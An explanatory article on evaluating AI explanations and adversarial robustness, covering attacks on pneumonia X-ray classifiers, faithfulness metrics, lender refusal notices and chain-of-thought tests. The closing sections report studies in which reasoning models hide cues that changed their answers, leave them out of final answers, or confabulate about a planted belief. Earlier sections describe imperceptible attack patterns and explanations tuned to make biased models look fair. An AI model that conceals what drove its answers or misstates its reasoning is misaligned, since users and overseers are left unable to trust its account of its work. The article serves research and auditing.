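# Testing AI explanations and adversarial robustness, and the harms the tests can cause

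## Explanations, adversarial attacks and the people affected by testing

Explanation tests and adversarial robustness tests examine more than how often an AI system is right. An explanation is any output offered as an account of why a model made a decision. Testing one means checking whether it is true and whether people can use it. A robustness test checks whether the system still behaves correctly when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Developers run these tests before they release a system, auditors run them when they certify or investigate one, and academic researchers run them to compare methods.

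The tests can harm the volunteers who take part in experiments, the patients whose scans serve as test material, and the doctors who later work with systems that passed. The harm can come from the test itself or from what somebody does with its result.

A program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can illustrate most of the basic ideas. Pneumonia is a lung infection that tends to show up on an X-ray as cloudy white areas, which radiologists call opacity. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell cloudy lungs from healthy ones, using 14,863 X-rays from a public collection. It was right on 91.7% of the X-rays they held back for testing. They chose not to improve it further, because an explanation should also help people understand a model's wrong decisions.

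### Four explanations of one decision

When the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for a patient's X-ray, a feature attribution scores each input feature for its influence on that output. The features of an image are its pixels, so the scores can form a coloured overlay, known as a saliency map or heatmap. Mertes and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and distributes the score backwards through the network to the pixels. The map shows where the influential pixels are but not what about them mattered. This is a handicap here because pneumonia clouds the same parts of the lung that look clear in a healthy person. Some people who worked with heatmaps concluded that the classifier was relying on the spine, the abdomen or the armpits.

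A counterfactual explanation shows a nearby input for which the decision would have been different. For the pneumonia patient, that is the same X-ray with the haze cleared away. Mertes and colleagues trained one image generator to turn cloudy lungs into clear ones and another to do the reverse, and they penalised both whenever the classifier's output failed to change. The resulting images changed the output in 94.68% of cases, compared with 37.75% without the penalty. Without it, the generators had learned a difference between the two sets of X-rays, which need not be the difference the classifier responds to. The penalty also pushed the generators towards images that the classifier assigned to the opposite class with near certainty, so the edits are large enough for a layperson to notice, but a radiologist might find them exaggerated.

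A stand-in model is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, builds a stand-in around a single image. It hides different patches of the X-ray, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The patches with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation. Fidelity, the measure of a stand-in's quality, is how often it gives the same output as the model it imitates. If the formula and the classifier agree on 90 of 100 altered copies, fidelity is 90%.

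Written explanations need a different kind of system, since this classifier outputs only two probabilities. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in text, for instance that haze in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia. A doctor can easily absorb such a sentence, but it may have little to do with the image. *CheXthought*, a 2026 dataset paper, tests for this by asking models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without giving them one, so any disease they report is invented. In breast imaging, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that answers, confidence and explanations were largely disconnected from the image evidence. The study could not determine whether the explanations reflected the decision process or were rationalisations.

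An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually relied on. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Mertes and colleagues gave participants credit for naming opacity as the deciding factor because opacity defined the training labels. It is reasonable to guess that the classifier relied on opacity, but the labels alone cannot prove it.

A more direct check is to hide part of the image and see whether the output changes. The value that replaces the hidden pixels is called the baseline. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used mid-grey, covering up to 256 small squares of each X-ray one at a time. None of the vision-language models whose heatmaps it tested both actually used the image and had a heatmap that marked the regions that mattered. Two conventional X-ray classifiers passed the study's checks, so the tests could detect a good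 heatmap.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats faithfulness and fidelity as two names for one property, as many researchers do. It helps to distinguish them, because a model standing in for the classifier could match its output on every image while using a different cue.

### An attack on a pneumonia classifier

An adversarial example is an input changed, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are made in similar ways, by searching for an image close to the original that gets a different output from the model. The counterfactual changes something a radiologist would recognise, such as haze, while the adversarial example usually changes pixel values in a pattern with no medical meaning.

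Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked another pneumonia classifier, which had classified 97.6% of its test X-rays correctly. They computed a single pattern and added it to every image. The pattern was almost imperceptible, with 4% of the magnitude of an average X-ray, but it changed the classifier's output on 81.7% of the test images. Random noise of the same magnitude changed the output on only 2.4%.

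Any claim that a model resists attack depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. *CoRPA* (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong output, from untargeted ones, which aim for any wrong output. Someone billing an insurer for treatment a patient never needed would want the specific output "pneumonia", and the survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* lists fraud among the possible consequences. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only send it images or practise on a substitute.

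The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on what the attacker can change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) set ε at 4/255 for a pneumonia dataset. In the usual convention, this means the attacker can change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

A pixel budget is a rough way to require that the altered image still show the same lungs. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) set no pixel budget in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray to mislead a classifier, then checked whether a clinician's reading had changed. The reading stayed the same in 95.9% of cases for images used to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but in only 73.8% for classifiers covering many diseases at once. In the other 26.2%, the clinician also read the redrawn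 image differently, so a new output from the classifier may not have been a mistake.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. An untried attack might lower that share further. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one model's robust accuracy on everyday images was 51.31% under one attack and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks. A sound test also includes adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the model's defences.

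The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. *Useful nonrobust features* reports its pneumonia results as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sick and healthy patients. An adversarially trained model scored 83.68% on unaltered X-rays and 73.85% under attack, while models that relied on fragile image patterns fell to 0% under attack.

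Adversarial attacks can disturb a model's explanations as well as its decisions. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked classifiers for children's chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Two of their attacks flipped 93–100% of the outputs, and in the X-ray they show, the heatmap also shifted. A heatmap's reliability on clean images therefore can't be used to predict what a doctor would see during an attack.

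### Three levels of explanation testing

In 2017 researchers had no agreed way to judge an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close the test comes to real use.

The tests furthest from real use, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally grounded, are run entirely by computer. The tester picks a measurable proxy for quality, such as how short the explanation is. One such test counts how many counterfactual X-rays change the classifier's output. These tests are inexpensive and need no volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for types of explanation that experiments with people have already validated, though they also suit immature methods and cases where an experiment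 on people would be unethical. The hard part is choosing the proxy, since a short explanation can still be useless.

Human-grounded tests, in which people do simplified tasks, come closer. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Mertes and colleagues tested 118 participants, nearly all without healthcare experience. Each saw 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier had got wrong, and tried to predict the classifier's output with the help of LRP, LIME or counterfactual images. The counterfactual group predicted far better than the other two. But the LIME group reported trusting the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown most of the difference.

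At the third level, called application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real job. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. Few studies reach this level. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* recruited 26 medical experts to judge two kinds of visual explanation for models that detect pneumonia and COVID-19. The experts were suitable participants, but they rated the explanations rather than using them to treat patients.

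Practice still falls short of the scheme. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly collected complaints from researchers in the field after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Many studies of explanations do not involve people, and replications are rare. A review of 160 publications found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable systems, with overlapping names and unclear boundaries.

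The seminar also sketched better experiments that deliberately include wrong AI outputs. Without them, a study cannot measure overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. One design, for doctors classifying tumours, has about 3 errors in 20 images. Another, for nurses deciding who gets an intensive-care bed, assumes an AI that is right 80% of the time.

### Who a test can affect

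Participants are the most visible of the people a test affects, and often the only ones a consent form covers. Tests also affect the people whose records they use. Mertes and colleagues drew their X-rays from a collection covering 26,600 patients. Some collections are restricted because they contain patients' records. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) could not print the hospital X-rays they tested on, so they used public ones as illustrations. Even if no image is published, an attacker may try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

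A system can work less well for one group than for another, and the difference in their test results is called a group gap. Subhash and colleagues point out that explanations, too, can be more accurate for some groups than for others. A test can also miss a group entirely. Mertes and colleagues turned away colour-blind volunteers because LRP and LIME displays do not suit them. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the results do not show how colour-blind users would fare with the same displays in a clinic.

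Testers themselves face risks, especially in red teaming, where people or programs act as attackers to find failures. Someone who spends the day prompting a chatbot to produce abusive or violent text has to read it. Tests can also affect bystanders, who take no part in them. If a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, testing an attack on the live system could delay the reading of a sick patient's scan.

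A system approved after testing can harm the people who later use or depend on it. They include the patient whose pneumonia a classifier misses, the doctor who relies on the classifier too much, and the nurse whose ordinary question about a drug dose gets a wrongful refusal, meaning that a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. These people seldom have a say. Stumpf and colleagues observe that they are usually absent from audits that follow a failure, because they never learned that the system had harmed them or lack the means to contest it.

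### Three sources of harm

A testing procedure can cause harm whatever the result. Participants in the pneumonia experiment could earn a bonus by correctly predicting the classifier's decisions, and those given LRP heatmaps reported more anger and less relaxation than those given counterfactual images. That harm is mild, but the feedback after each X-ray was the classifier's decision, which was wrong half the time, and the counterfactual group finished more confident than the others that they could detect pneumonia in future. Researchers who run such a study should clearly correct this feedback before participants leave.

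A misleading test result does harm when somebody acts on it. Lotfinia and colleagues gave a language model questions about X-rays without the X-rays. On 452 questions where the disease or abnormality was always present, it scored 91.8%, several points above a model that used the images. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with varied correct answers, the language model scored 46.4%. A hospital that chose between the two models by their scores on the first set of questions would have bought one that doesn't use the patient's X-ray.

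Developers can also cause harm by changing a system to make it score better. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy, but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that it often lowers performance on unaltered images. For example, if a hospital reads 10,000 chest X-rays a year, a drop of two percentage points in ordinary accuracy would give 200 more patients a wrong output each year, with no benefit in return if the system is never attacked.

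## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a tester would need to know which features the model relied on, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. If a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights the armpit, the classifier may be using the armpit, or the heatmap may be wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can't reliably tell which is the case by looking at the explanation. A hospital that guesses wrong could reject a working classifier or keep a faulty one.

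Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They change the input, the model or the training data, and check whether the results are what they would expect if the explanation were faithful. They have no standard way to do this. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

### Deletion and insertion

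The two most popular tests, deletion and insertion, check whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really drive the output. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the model on one input and record the output, such as a 0.9 probability of pneumonia.
2. Rank the input's features by their scores in the explanation.
3. Replace the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, run the model again and record the new output.
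4. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original features is left.
5. Plot the output against the number of features replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the first few removals do most of the damage, so the output falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an input made up entirely of baseline values and restores the original features, most important first. Here a good ranking makes the output rise quickly, which gives a large area. In either test, the area can be a plain average:

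area = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d) / d

where d is the number of features and sᵢ is the output after the i-th change. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

The tester has to choose which output to record, and the choice can change whether a high score is good or bad. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text at a time and records how often the model's classification flips, rather than a probability. Removing important words should cause more flips, so a good explanation has a large deletion area and a small insertion area. A reader who compared these scores with probability-based ones could easily mistake the worst method for the best.

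An area also means little without a baseline. A common baseline is to remove the features in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 series of sales figures. The explanation's order beat random order by an average of 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. The insertion gap was larger but varied much more between series, so the statistical evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.0027, against 0.000029 for deletion). Because the explanation method samples some of its data at random, the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, and both gaps remained significant. Beating random order is still weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because an explanation can do so while ranking the most important feature third.

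### What replaces a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so a tester removes a feature by replacing its value with a baseline. On an image, the baseline might be black, grey, a blur or random noise. In a table of customer data, it might be zero or the average customer's value.

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a model computes f = 2a + b + 3c, and one person's values are a = 3, b = 5 and c = 1, so the output is 14. The table shows how far the output falls when a tester replaces one feature at a time.

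| Feature | Person's value | Drop with a baseline of zero | Drop with a baseline of (2.5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| b | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Feature a is the most important when the baseline is all zeros, but the least important with the other baseline, because this person's value of 3 is barely above that baseline's value of 2.5.

Changing the baseline can also change which explanation wins a deletion test. Suppose explanation P ranks the features a, b, c and explanation Q ranks them b, c, a. With zeros as the baseline, deleting features in P's order lowers the output to 8, 3 and 0, an average of 3.67. Q's order gives 9, 6 and 0, an average of 5, so P wins with the lower average. With the other baseline, P's order gives 13, 9 and 6, an average of 9.33, and Q's gives 10, 7 and 6, an average of 7.67, so Q wins, although the model, the person and the explanations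 are the same.

Both results are correct, but the one with the zero baseline explains why the output is 14 rather than 0, while the other explains why it is 14 rather than 6, the output for somebody whose values are 2.5, 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present their result as the only correct one. That is fair mathematically, but a person refused a loan probably doesn't want to know how they differ from someone whose income, savings and age are all zero.

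*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for all models that add up weighted features, as the one above does. With a baseline of zero, the best deletion order ranks features by weight times value. If the tester adds random noise to features instead, the best order depends only on the weights. Some explanation methods report weights and others report weight times value, so the choice of baseline can favour one method.

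Picard and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real image classifier. They applied more than 15 explanation methods to ResNet50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their 11 baselines included zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. On more than 2,000 images, the deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the baseline. The insertion rankings, computed from 14,000 explanations, were much steadier. They also tested a vision transformer, a classifier of a different design, using nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. Its deletion rankings were similarly unstable, and its insertion rankings were less steady than ResNet50's. Subtracting one test's area from the other's did not solve the problem.

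Møller and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they compared three explanation methods on one classifier, using noise, zeros and blur as baselines. The scores changed a lot (the best method's fell from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blur), but the ranking stayed the same. Three methods are too few to outweigh the larger study, though a method with a big lead may well keep it when the baseline changes.

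One response is to average over several baselines, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and a blur. This makes it harder to pick a favourable baseline, but it would hide a reversal like the one between P and Q, so it is better to report the separate scores too.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features produces strange inputs, such as an X-ray with grey holes, or a loan applicant who is zero years old and has a twenty-year credit history. The training data contained nothing like them. The model's output may fall because the input is strange, even if the removed feature did not matter.

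In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held most of the information needed, so the original classifier failed largely because the altered images were unfamiliar.

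This also casts doubt on the steadiness of insertion rankings. An insertion test starts with an image that is entirely baseline. Picard and colleagues measured how far each image was from the training data in the model's representation, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far away. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data again. By contrast, most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data, so insertion may be less trustworthy than deletion even though its rankings are steadier.

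None of the usual baselines avoids the problem. Those that removed information most effectively also produced the strangest images. Some did not remove all the information, since the classifier sometimes confidently predicted an object from an image made entirely of the baseline.

Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator can badly mislead the tester. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful explanation would rank the snow first. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the tester wrongly concludes that the snow was irrelevant. Picard and colleagues propose computing a blank image for each model that produces almost no activity near the model's output. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines, but every model needs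 its own blank, and the search may not find the best one.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed an explanation for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a model from scratch on the altered images. If the explanation had found the informative pixels, this model should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed.

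They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the test began removing the informative ones.

On photographs, several popular explanation methods did no better than removing pixels at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. For three of the methods tested, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels ranked most important had been removed.

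Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each. This required 120 training runs, so the researchers did not attempt it on ImageNet.

The test also examines a different model from the one that made the decision. Suppose a bank's model relies on applicants' stated income, and the data also include income from payslips. When the tester removes the stated income and retrains, the new model can learn to use the payslips. Accuracy then barely changes, so a feature that the bank's model used looks unimportant. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining shows which features matter to a model's overall accuracy rather than to a specific prediction. The test can therefore help a developer choose an explanation method, but it can't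 confirm the reason given in an applicant's refusal letter.

### Randomising the model

Another test, which takes less work, is to damage the model on purpose. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, the tester replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers. In the other, the tester trains a model on data with shuffled labels, so that it can learn nothing useful. Either way, the explanation should change a lot, because whatever it described is no longer there.

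For some methods, the heatmap hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. An outline of the lungs looks convincing on an X-ray even if it contains no information about the classifier. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network from the original experiments that was trained on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could only guess, but many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps for it.

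Recent papers report the result of this check as a number. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared heatmaps from a trained model with those from a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.278, and the selected regions overlapped by only about 4%. The heatmaps therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned.

The pass mark is less clear. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* says only two methods fully passed in 2018, while Sarpong and Commey's summary of the same experiments says four passed both versions. The counts may differ because some pairs of heatmaps looked alike to the eye but differed numerically. Results also depend on the test images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later variant that uses images with several objects or parts of objects. Guided backpropagation,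 a popular method that failed the original check, passes this variant. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of its network and treats the result as a supplementary diagnostic, because other researchers have found shortcomings in checks that start at the output end.

Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, at least for uses that depend on what the model learned, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favor. A program that drew a new random pattern every time would pass, because its patterns for the original and damaged models would look nothing alike.

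### Stability

A stability test measures how far the explanation moves when the input barely does. Sarpong and Commey describe a common version called max-sensitivity. If φ(x) is the explanation for input x, and r is the largest change to the input that the tester allows, then:

max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars denote the distance between two explanations or two inputs. Møller and colleagues used a related measure that takes the average change instead of the largest. Lower scores mean steadier explanations. A simple map of the model's sensitivity to each pixel scored 1.332, and their own method scored 0.152.

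An unfaithful explanation can get a low score. For example, an explanation that gave the same answer for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. An accurate explanation can also get a high score. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two risk scores, a and b. For an applicant with a = 5.01 and b = 5.00, the output is 5.01 and a small change in a would alter it, so an explanation based on sensitivity gives a all the credit. For an applicant with a = 5.00 and b = 5.01, the output is the same but b gets all the credit. Each explanation accurately describes the model at that point.

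The two applicants might still reasonably complain that nearly identical applications received different reasons. Averaging the explanation over nearby inputs would split the credit roughly equally between a and b. Sarpong and Commey report that, under certain conditions, such smoothing makes explanations steadier without making them worse at predicting how the output changes.

### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

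Even with the baseline fixed, two reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four features and an output of 20. Replacing each feature on its own with a baseline of zero lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three explanations of this output by three criteria:

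- Infidelity compares the explanation's scores with the actual drops, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the two top-ranked features and measures how much output is lost. Lower is better, because the chosen features should be enough to support the output.
- Comprehensiveness removes the two top-ranked features and measures how much output is lost. Higher is better, because the output should depend on them.

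| Explanation's scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 (best) | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 (best) | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 (best) |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three criteria. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts how much the output drops when any single feature is removed, but it scores worst on the other two criteria because the features interact. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, but keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of just 1.

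This example has no measurement error, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from the idea of faithfulness itself. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of scores could be a claim about what happens when each feature changes, a claim about the order of importance, or a way of picking out the few features that matter most, and the criteria test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues find that eight published criteria differ in the comparisons they make, what they count as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results.

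Other researchers have concluded from the same kind of disagreement that some of these measures are too unreliable for real use, which seems too strong if the tester can say what the explanation is for. A developer looking for a feature to delete wants to know what the output depends on, so comprehensiveness is a natural choice. A doctor who will see only two highlighted regions of a scan may care more about whether those regions are enough to support the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. A tester can still choose the main measure to fit the use and publish the others beside it.

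### What to fix before the test

All these choices give a tester, or a company testing its own product, plenty of room to find a favourable result. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust the settings of an evaluation until it gives the answer they want, or tune explanations to score well without reflecting the model. The best protection is to write down the choices before seeing any results:

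- the claim that the explanation makes to its user, and the main criterion that tests it
- the output to record, such as a probability or a changed label
- the features to remove, whether single pixels, larger patches or groups of related columns, and how many to remove at each step
- the baseline, the reason for choosing it, and at least one alternative
- the comparison, such as random order, and the number of random seeds
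- the inputs to test, and the score that will count as a pass

The report should then include every planned result, with the average and the spread across inputs, and separate figures for different groups of people where the data allow. If two explanation methods give different explanations, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline and are run with enough computation. It makes sense to say that the methods disagree only after these checks.

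Testers should also ask whether the developer trained the explanation method on the test itself. Møller and colleagues openly built a method that learns to maximise the insertion and deletion scores. It had the highest average of the nine methods they compared, although it came fifth on one of the four classifiers. Their approach is sensible for someone who defines faithfulness by those scores, but a high score on a test that a method was trained to pass is weak evidence of anything else. Møller and colleagues therefore also reported stability, a randomisation check and the smallest share of the image they had to remove to change the classification. The last is another removal test with a baseline of zero, so it is the least independent of the three.

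### When a misleading explanation passes

An explanation that passes a test it should have failed, or passes the wrong test, can harm people who apply for loans. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice is supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, and to discourage lenders from discriminating.

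Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It compares the applicant with the profile of an approved customer, divides the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. The approved profile is a baseline, and changing it can change which reason comes first, as in the example with a, b and c. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several possible profiles and illustrate the procedure with a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know what kept them from qualifying.

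The way the procedure divides the difference can also mislead applicants. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and a large number of recent credit applications adds 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

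Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would score zero, and the notice might mention neither. A lender should check for such combinations before relying on either rule.

A misleadingly good faithfulness score may lead an auditor to stop looking for bias. An unfaithful explanation could let a lender give a harmless-sounding reason for a refusal that was really based on race or sex, and explanations can also be manipulated to make a biased model look fair. Applicants are poorly placed to discover the problem because each sees only their own notice. Before accepting the score, the auditor should at least rerun the test with a different baseline and a second criterion, and directly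 compare the model's decisions for applicants who differ only in the protected characteristic or in something closely tied to it, such as postcode.

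## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its answers

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought. Explanations and chains of thought are both harder to test than a heatmap, because a deletion test needs a score for each feature, which written reasons don't provide.

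A fluent explanation can also be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark, but planted the concept "antibiotic" in the model itself. In its reasoning, the model stated that the user had first asked about a quark and then changed the topic to antibiotics. The user had not changed the topic, but the model wrote a haiku about antibiotics.

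Testers check a model's reasons indirectly, by looking for behaviour that doesn't fit them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives the example of a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

### Planting a cue

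A more controlled test gives the model a known reason to change its answer:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of those explanations acknowledge the cue.

The score is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3.

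Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they swayed models with cues such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and the models' reasoning didn't mention the cues. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

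Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Five of the cues were added text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of cue more often than others. They acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A tester who plants only suspicious cues may therefore overestimate how often a model discloses ordinary influences.

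The score also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's first method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The second used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the professor cue, the first method gave a score of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the first method and seventh by the second. The second, stricter method is better because a model can mention the professor in passing and then present an unrelated argument as its reason.

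Even by the second method, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the judge was more generous and the model may have changed since the earlier test. Scores from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same cues and judge.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a cleaner design. Its cues always point to wrong answers, and it includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. The questions are also open-ended, so a model that switches answers at random is unlikely to give the cued one. On a question with four options, it would pick the cued answer a third of the time, which would look like the cue's influence.

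The tester should also score the text that users will see. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, the user may never learn about the cue. Based on vendors' documentation as of May 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists OpenAI as showing summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and some Anthropic models as omitting the reasoning by default.

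### Incomplete explanations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to cue tests because an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than false. They ran a cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed in every setting. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the cue.

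They also sampled many explanations for the same question. If c of n explanations mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations does so is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 explanations out of 10 mention the cue, the chance is 20% for one explanation and 78% for five. With the professor cue, one model reached nearly 90% at 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 50%. More samples made little difference when the cue was hidden in the question's formatting or in the pattern of marks on example answers.

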